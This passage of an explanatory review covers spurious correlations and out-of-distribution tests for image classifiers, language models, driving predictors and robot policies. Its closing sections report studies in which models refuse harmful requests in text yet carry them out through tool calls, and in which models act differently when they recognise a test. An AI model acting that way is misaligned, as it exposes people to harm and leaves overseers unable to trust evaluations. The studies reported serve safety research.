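The random subsets show that taking a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the trend. The result for the farthest images agrees with the earlier finding that a large distance does not always mean a large failure, because distance does not account for how features relate to labels.

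Another possible explanation is that the search collects images with wrong labels, and the most misclassified images help to test this. In a two-class task, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly agrees with only 10% of the wrong labels, while a model that classifies 80% correctly agrees with 20%. Better models would therefore do worse on mislabelled images even if they used no shortcut. If wrong labels were the main cause, overall accuracy should have a clearly negative correlation with accuracy on the most misclassified images. A correlation near zero is evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive, because these images may also include hard ones that better models classify more accurately.

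When vision-language models were tested on zero-shot classification, the correlation on the selected subsets was positive for all five image datasets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. If wrong labels had caused the reversal in the other models, they should have penalised the better vision-language models too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what the other models learned from the training data. The researchers warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, since the division into ID and OOD images may not apply to them.

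These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are products of chance, but they do not identify the spurious features. In the chest X-rays, the selected images differed from the full test set in patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices appeared, and in some diagnoses. For example, 68% of the selected images fell into a category of less common conditions around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full test set. The share of X-rays without a finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so label shift does not explain the result. For the photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but they acknowledge that this approach was unreliable. One answer for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was the implausible "x-ray or radiographic".

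A search on held-out ID images would be a useful further control, because a reversed subset can exist without any shift. In the cat-and-dog example, 10% of the ID images also show animals in the other place, and classifiers D, B and E do progressively worse on them. Comparing the two searches would help separate failures caused by the new domain from those already present in the old one.

The paper's preprint describes accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples, while the conference abstract by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues says only that it "can be" one. The experiments support the weaker wording better, because they cover seven test sets and don't measure how common the problem is.

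The overall score is the right guide for someone who cares only about the total number of correct answers, so one could object that a correlation that improves accuracy over the whole test set should not count as spurious. But a hospital also needs to know whether a better average comes with more errors for some of its patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues add that a social bias can be present in both the training and the test data, in which case relying on it looks harmless in the average.

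The selected subsets are better used alongside the full test than in place of it. Because of how the subsets are selected, models with low in-distribution accuracy tend to do well on them, so ranking by the subsets alone would favour weak models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend developing methods that improve accuracy on both the subsets and the full test.

### Estimating accuracy without test labels

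All of these checks need labelled test data. Several algorithms try to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled images, for example by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten of them on 29 datasets and provides 1,444 trained models for testing such algorithms. The algorithms worked on artificial corruptions such as blur, which earlier studies had mostly used, but performed poorly on varied natural shifts.

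The estimation algorithms also failed on subpopulation shifts with a strong spurious correlation. This is understandable for estimates based on confidence, because a classifier that relies on location is as confident about a dog indoors as about a cat indoors. To examine the cause, *ODP-Bench* applied five of the algorithms separately to each of the seven classes in PACS, which creates subpopulations without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was then between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that the spurious correlations caused the failure, but PACS differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

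Performance estimates made without labels are least reliable when a model relies on a shortcut, which is when users worried about context most need a warning.

### One name for several tests

A score can also mislead because readers assume it comes from a different test. At least three versions of the MetaShift cat-and-dog task are in use under the same name:

| | Yang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
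|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,276 | 1,024 | 1,123 |
| Cats in training | Mostly indoors, some outdoors | 348 with beds, 202 with sofas | 380 with beds, 231 with sofas |
| Dogs in training | Mostly outdoors, some indoors | 350 with bikes, 124 with benches | 367 with bikes, 145 with benches |
| Validation images | 349 | 81, all with shelves | 81, all with shelves |
| Test images | 874, indoors and outdoors | 460, all with shelves | 460, all with shelves |
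| Worst-group accuracy of ERM | 82.1% | 64.2% | 61.3% |

Yang et al. test a subpopulation shift, since all four groups occur in their training data. Luo et al. and Yadav et al. test domain generalisation, since none of their training images belong to the shelf group. Their training data also contain no exceptions to the link between animal and context.

"Worst-group accuracy" is also calculated over different groups. Yang and colleagues use it for the lowest of four accuracies, but in the shelf test it is the lower of two, one for each animal.

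The choice of version changes which method looks best. This table compares worst-group accuracies from Yang and colleagues, who used no context labels, with those in Yadav and colleagues' paper:

| Method | Indoor and outdoor test | Shelf test |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 83.1% | 67.1% |
| ERM | 82.1% | 61.3% |
| DFR | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| LISA | 79.0% | 59.8% |

DFR is slightly worse than ERM in the first test but 11.5 points better in the second, where it retrains its last layer on images with shelves. The range from best to worst is about 4 points in the first test and 13 in the second. A reader who overlooked the difference between the tests could also compare the 81.7% for Yadav and colleagues' own method with the 82.1% that Yang and colleagues report for ERM, and conclude that the new method is no better than ordinary training. It beats ERM by 20 points when both are tested on the same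 images.

Like MetaShift, NICO++ and Waterbirds vary between papers. Yang and colleagues' version of NICO++ has 60 classes and 62,657 training images, and ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%. Yadav and colleagues' version has only foxes and wolves, with 2,006 training images, and ERM scores 74.9%. Even for Waterbirds, which has a standard split, Luo and colleagues list 4,795 training images and Yadav and colleagues list 4,756, with the difference entirely in the number of water birds on water.

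### What to state with a result

Authors can prevent most of these misunderstandings by listing the number of images in every group of the training, validation and test sets, as Luo and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues do in their supplements. If a dataset has overlapping subsets, authors should also explain how they handled images that belong to more than one. They should state which version of the code they used too, as Yang and colleagues do in specifying the "unmixed" version of the cat-and-dog data.

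A paper should specify what each method had access to, including context labels, validation images from the test contexts and, as far as possible, the pretraining data. Otherwise, a comparison between two methods with the same training set may look fair when only one method had access to images from a test context, such as a shelf.

Accuracy for each group is more informative than the lowest value alone, especially when reported with the number of test images and the variation between training runs. The shelf test has 201 cats, so an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about 3.4 points from the choice of images. ERM's accuracy also varied by 3.4 points between Yadav and colleagues' three runs. If false alarms are a serious problem, the paper should also report precision, which can fall as worst-group accuracy rises.

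Evaluations should report in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy together, for models that differ in more than size. If the two rise together, a pattern called "accuracy on the line", the result is poor evidence that a method resists spurious correlations. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers advise preferring benchmarks without this pattern and not relying on averages over several datasets, which can hide large differences between the datasets. They also warn against choosing a model by an evaluation that does not match its intended use.

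For datasets without context labels, researchers can report accuracy on the subsets that OODSelect found. Repeating the search would take a lot of computation, since it used up to 4,200 trained models per dataset, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the selected examples. Researchers can test a new model on them without additional training if it uses the same split of the data into ID and OOD.

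## Does the same problem arise for language models, agents and robots?

A question usually has the same answer when it is worded in an unfamiliar way, just as a dog is still a dog in an unfamiliar place. For a language model, the context includes the wording and format of the prompt, the source of the task and any solved examples in the prompt. For an agent, which takes actions as well as giving answers, the context also includes the available tools. For a robot, it includes the camera angle and the other objects on the table.

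*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The prompt contained three sets of walking directions that all led back to the starting point. The model then had to say whether walking four steps north, two south, three east and one west would also lead back. It answered yes, although these directions end two steps north and two steps east of the start. According to Wang and colleagues, the model copied the answer from the third example, which also had four moves. But the answer to all three examples was "yes", so the model may just have repeated the answer they shared.

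### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

To test whether a language model generalises, researchers often evaluate it on a second dataset for the same task. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests reveal reliance on spurious features. They studied models that answer a question by selecting words from a given passage.

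One shortcut is to choose a likely answer that appears in the passage near words from the question. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the passage reads "The bridge opened, after a strike in 1930 had delayed the work, in 1932." A model that picks the date nearest to "opened" answers 1930. The shortcut still works for the many passages where the nearest date is the right one.

All the models were trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of five known shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut solves and those that it doesn't, and measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They ranked the models by average reliance and compared that ranking with rankings by accuracy on each dataset. The table shows the Kendall rank correlations.

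| Dataset used to rank the models | Correlation with the ranking by shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.09 means that the two rankings agree on only about 55% of pairs of models. Two of the five OOD datasets were therefore much worse guides than the ID test. The ID test had an advantage, because accuracy and reliance on shortcuts were measured on the same questions. The study also covered only a small number of models, so the differences among the top four datasets mean little.

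A new dataset can fail to reveal a shortcut because the shortcut works there too. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of network on each of several datasets and found that the datasets shared many shortcuts. On questions where SQuAD's shortcuts failed, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% for the network trained on SQuAD, but by 15.3% for the one trained on TriviaQA and 16.2% for the one trained on SearchQA.

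Shared shortcuts are only part of the explanation, because TriviaQA was the best test of reliance on shortcuts but one of the worst datasets for training. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format also matters. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions passages contain unusual separators or references, so accuracy on them may mostly reflect how well a model handles this formatting.

### Holding out whole tasks

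*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out a general method from a few examples. One model reads three solved examples and writes a strategy, and a second model applies the strategy to new questions. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Tan and colleagues kept 44 of 108 tasks, selecting those that have clear answers and depend more on a rule than on outside knowledge. The selected tasks contain 356 subtasks and 123,845 examples in six categories, including logic, language and spatial reasoning.

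The in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples of the subtasks in the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ clearly from the training data in source, format or required ability. Wang and colleagues trained models with StrategyBench and describe three levels of OOD test. To compare the levels, they trained a small network to predict Qwen3-4B's accuracy on each task from its accuracy on the ID tasks.

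| Held out from training | Similarity of required abilities | R² of the prediction | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual examples only | – | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
| 28 subtasks | 0.74 | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| 19 tasks | 0.51 | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| 7 categories | 0.29 | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Results on familiar tasks therefore become a poorer guide as the held-out tasks become less similar. (Tan and colleagues list only six categories, so the seven in the table must come from a different division.)

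A lower R² means that accuracy is harder to predict, not that it is lower. Before training on StrategyBench, Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% on the ID test and 53.3% on the OOD test, so the OOD questions were easier for it. Wang and colleagues then trained it to write better strategies, rewarding it based on how well a fixed model answered questions using those strategies. Accuracy rose by 35.3 points to 64.7% on the familiar tasks of the ID test, but by only 9.7 points to 63.0% on the new tasks of the OOD test.

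The difference between ID and OOD gains varied by model. Gemma-3-4B gained 17.0 points on the ID test and 10.7 on the OOD test, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.0 and 4.0 points. Training can also make a model worse on new tasks. MetaICL, an older method that trains a model to learn from examples in its prompt, raised Qwen3-4B's ID accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered its OOD accuracy by 24.7.

### Driving scenes sorted by a measured property

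Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, divide existing data by a property that a program can measure. Their models predict where a car will go next from its recent path, the road map and the movements of other road users. The method needs two functions. One computes a property of each scene, and the other decides from this property which scenes to withhold from training. Navarro and colleagues applied it in three ways to about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data:

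- They counted the road users that don't affect the car, such as distant pedestrians, and withheld the 15% of scenes with the most. In the test, they also removed these road users from the scenes.
- They scored how much each scene demands of the car for safety, and withheld the top 15%.
- They turned each road map into a graph, grouped similar graphs and withheld the most distinct groups, which were mostly long, straight roads.

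Each model predicts six possible paths. The error is the distance between the car's true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. The table shows the change from familiar to withheld scenes. One simple model used only the car's own path, and the other four also used the map and other road users.

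| Withheld scenes | Error of the simple model | Error of the other four | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.2% | −0.7% to +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users | +12.3% | +21.3% to +27.4% | −21.9% |
| High safety demands | +3.0% | +8.1% to +21.2% | +25.6% |
| Distinct road layouts | −4.6% | +7.6% to +36.6% | −5.4% |

The simple model helps separate unfamiliar scenes from difficult ones. Its error fell on the withheld road layouts, so the car's movements there were probably no harder to predict. The other models' errors rose, which suggests they had learned something about the familiar maps that didn't hold on the new ones.

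In the first of the three tests, removing the irrelevant road users cannot have affected the simple model, because its input does not include them. Its error still rose by 12.3%, so crowded scenes must differ in other ways. Up to about half of the other models' increase could come from those differences. Testing those models on the same crowded scenes with no road users removed would show how much does. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

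### Robot tasks with the same goal

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) changes the conditions of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Many robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, now succeed on almost all of LIBERO's tasks. But some policies still reached for the usual place after the researchers moved or removed the target object. Replacing the instruction with meaningless text also hardly changed the movements. In LIBERO, the scene may be enough to predict the movement, much as an image classifier can predict a cat from the sofa in a photo.

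Of the benchmark's 42 kinds of change, 22 happen before the robot starts, such as moving the camera, and 20 happen while it is working, such as putting an obstacle in its path. The goal and the criterion for success stay the same. The researchers checked the 1,648 combinations of task and change in six rounds of review. They tested 17 policies on eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks and reserved the other 32 for training.

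Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% without any change. They fell by an average of 32.1 percentage points when the change came before the task began and by 26.5 points when it came during the task. Which timing was more harmful depended on what changed. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place to put the object moved before the task began, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed, the same policy succeeded in 6.3% of attempts if the change came before the task began and 60.8% if it came during the task.

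Several changes at once can cause far more failures than each one alone. The policy Cosmos succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with one change to the task conditions and in 99.2% with one change to the surroundings. With both changes, it succeeded in only 12.9%, compared with the roughly 87% expected if the two caused failures independently. The other four policies tested succeeded in between 9.2% and 12.5% of attempts. These results are all close to one in eight, so the policies may have solved one of the eight tasks and failed the other seven. An error in how the simulation combines the two changes could produce the same pattern.

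The researchers also trained one policy, π0.5, on ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, with five kinds of change. On the test tasks, which were new to the policy, its average success rate under these changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of this gain came from tests with obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a moved camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The policy had trained on the same kinds of change it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would cope with a kind it hadn't trained on.

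### Is the source of the shift known?

These tests differ in how precisely they can explain a failure.

| Test | How it creates the shift | What could explain a drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Changes one condition of a task | That condition |
| *ControlledShifts* | Withholds scenes by one measured property | That property, or anything that varies with it |
| *StrategyBench* | Withholds subtasks, tasks or categories | The rule, the format, the source or the required ability |
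| Another question-answering dataset | Uses data from a different source | Any difference between the two sources |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is most like the tests that paste an animal onto a new background, and *ControlledShifts* is most like MetaShift, which divides existing photographs by their tags. The last two tests are more like WILDS, where a new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways at once. Štefánik and colleagues could say more about the causes of failure only because earlier studies had identified particular shortcuts.

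### Does trained behaviour carry over to new contexts?

The tests described so far have a correct answer or a clear goal. Developers also train language models to express certain values and refuse harmful requests, and they need this behaviour to hold in contexts the training did not cover.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences of five language models depend on the task. The models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits, such as "better vibes" or higher life expectancy. They made these comparisons either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 126,000 comparisons, covering every pair in both orders 20 times.

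For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts. The preferences differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, while chance would produce about 5%. The share ranged from 25% for Llama-3.1-8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the context had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the question or changing the randomness of the model's output. In a second experiment, the models' implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

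A different answer about vibes is not an error in the way that calling a dog a cat is, but the preferences also differed in 31% of the comparisons for life expectancy and democracy, which can be checked against facts or established measures. Every model favoured richer countries more under the prompt with no stated purpose than it did on average, so that prompt, which earlier studies had used, was not a neutral midpoint.

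For safety training, the change from chatting to acting may matter more than a change of topic. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests in text but carried them out through tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Prompts that stressed safety made the models refuse more often in text. However, the safety of their tool calls did not differ significantly between a condition without monitoring and one with enforcement in any of the six models. The paper hypothesizes that choosing a tool and writing text rely on partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects how models write text.

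*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions. One is that good behaviour carries over from training situations to new ones. The other is that it carries over from a language model on its own to the same model inside an agent, where software gives it tools. The paper cites an experiment in which ordinary training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. It adds that the usual size of this gap is unknown.

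*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why safe behaviour may be harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. Suppose a drone has learned to fly to several places around a danger zone. If the destination moves slightly, the shortest route changes slightly, but the best safe route may switch to the other side of the zone.

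Their proof is about a simpler system. A matrix Q describes the task by setting the penalty for each deviation from the target state. The best controller multiplies the current state by another matrix, K(Q), to choose the next action. The Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the controller is to the task:

Lip(K) = max ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The maximum (strictly, a supremum) is over all pairs of tasks. If the constant is 2, a new task at a distance of 0.1 from a training task needs a controller that differs from the training task's controller by at most 0.2, or at most 2 if the constant is 20. Slutzky and colleagues compare controllers that are best on average with safe ones, which are best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to how many times larger the constant can be for the safe controllers.

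The constant describes the worst pair of tasks, so a large constant does not mean that a model will fail on a particular task. But experiments with a simulated drone and with a language model that handled customer records were consistent with the theory. In both cases, models learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks.

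Other experiments show that trained behaviour can carry over. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) used only 55 file-system tasks to set up several defences for agents, then tested those defences with eight other kinds of software, including a database and a shopping site. Attacks succeeded 41.0–63.4% of the time against undefended agents, depending on the model. An existing defence, MAGE, reduced this to 15.9–33.6%, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every case. These agents were already using tools when the researchers set up the defences, so the result does not contradict *Mind the GAP*. Safety may carry over from one set of tools to another more easily than from text to tools.

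*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that trained beliefs can also persist in new settings. The researchers trained models to react like a person with a particular belief, such as that they are worthless, in conversations with a counsellor. They then gave the models a questionnaire, either with the usual instructions for an AI assistant or with no instructions. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the models chose the trained belief more often than chance would predict. This test is easy to pass, because a belief could become much weaker in a new setting and still be chosen more often than chance would predict.

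### When a test is itself a context

A language model may recognise that a prompt is part of a test, for example because the situation is artificial or the format is familiar. If it then behaves differently, testing and deployment are different contexts, and the test results are a biased measure of the model's behaviour in deployment.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it does not. If it recognises half of the test prompts, its measured refusal rate is 87.5%. If it suspects a test in only 2% of harmful requests from real users, its refusal rate in deployment is

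0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 80% = 80.3%

It would then comply with 19.7% of harmful requests instead of the measured 12.5%. This is a subpopulation shift, with recognised and unrecognised prompts as the two groups.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looked in models' written reasoning for signs that they recognized they were being tested. Models refused more often when their reasoning mentioned a test of either safety or ability. Recognizing the test may not have caused the refusals, since a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models in eight experiments and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

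One could try to correct the bias by counting only responses that do not mention a test. In the example, this would give 80%, close to the true rate. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the prompts it fails to recognise as tests may still differ from real requests.

### Where the comparison with image subsets breaks down

A MetaShift user can remove every photograph tagged "shelf" from the training data and then test on shelves. Outsiders can't do this for most language models because developers don't disclose the training data. The same difficulty arises with CLIP, but language models are trained on an even wider range of tasks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, withheld some of BIG-Bench's tasks from their own training, but BIG-Bench is public, so Qwen3-4B may already have been trained on those tasks.

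Contexts are also much harder to list. The 42 kinds of change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* already form 861 pairs and 11,480 sets of three, and its results suggest that performance under single changes is a poor predictor of performance under combinations. Prompts can vary in wording, language, length, earlier conversation and available tools, and this list has no natural end. Worst-group accuracy therefore provides a weaker guarantee here than it does for photographs. The lowest score among the tested contexts is only an upper limit on the lowest score overall, because an untested context could be worse.

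The right behaviour can also depend on the context, whereas the correct label for a dog is "dog" in any setting. An agent that can transfer money should perhaps ask for confirmation, where a chatbot would explain how to make the transfer. Researchers have to decide what the model should do in each context before they count a change in behaviour as a failure.

Researchers can still measure the effect of a single difference without access to the training data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a model twice with the same prompts and safety rules, once with tools for transferring money and once without. Any consistent difference in how well the model follows the rules must come from the tools. The test covers only one financial task, so it cannot show whether tools have the same effect in other tasks.
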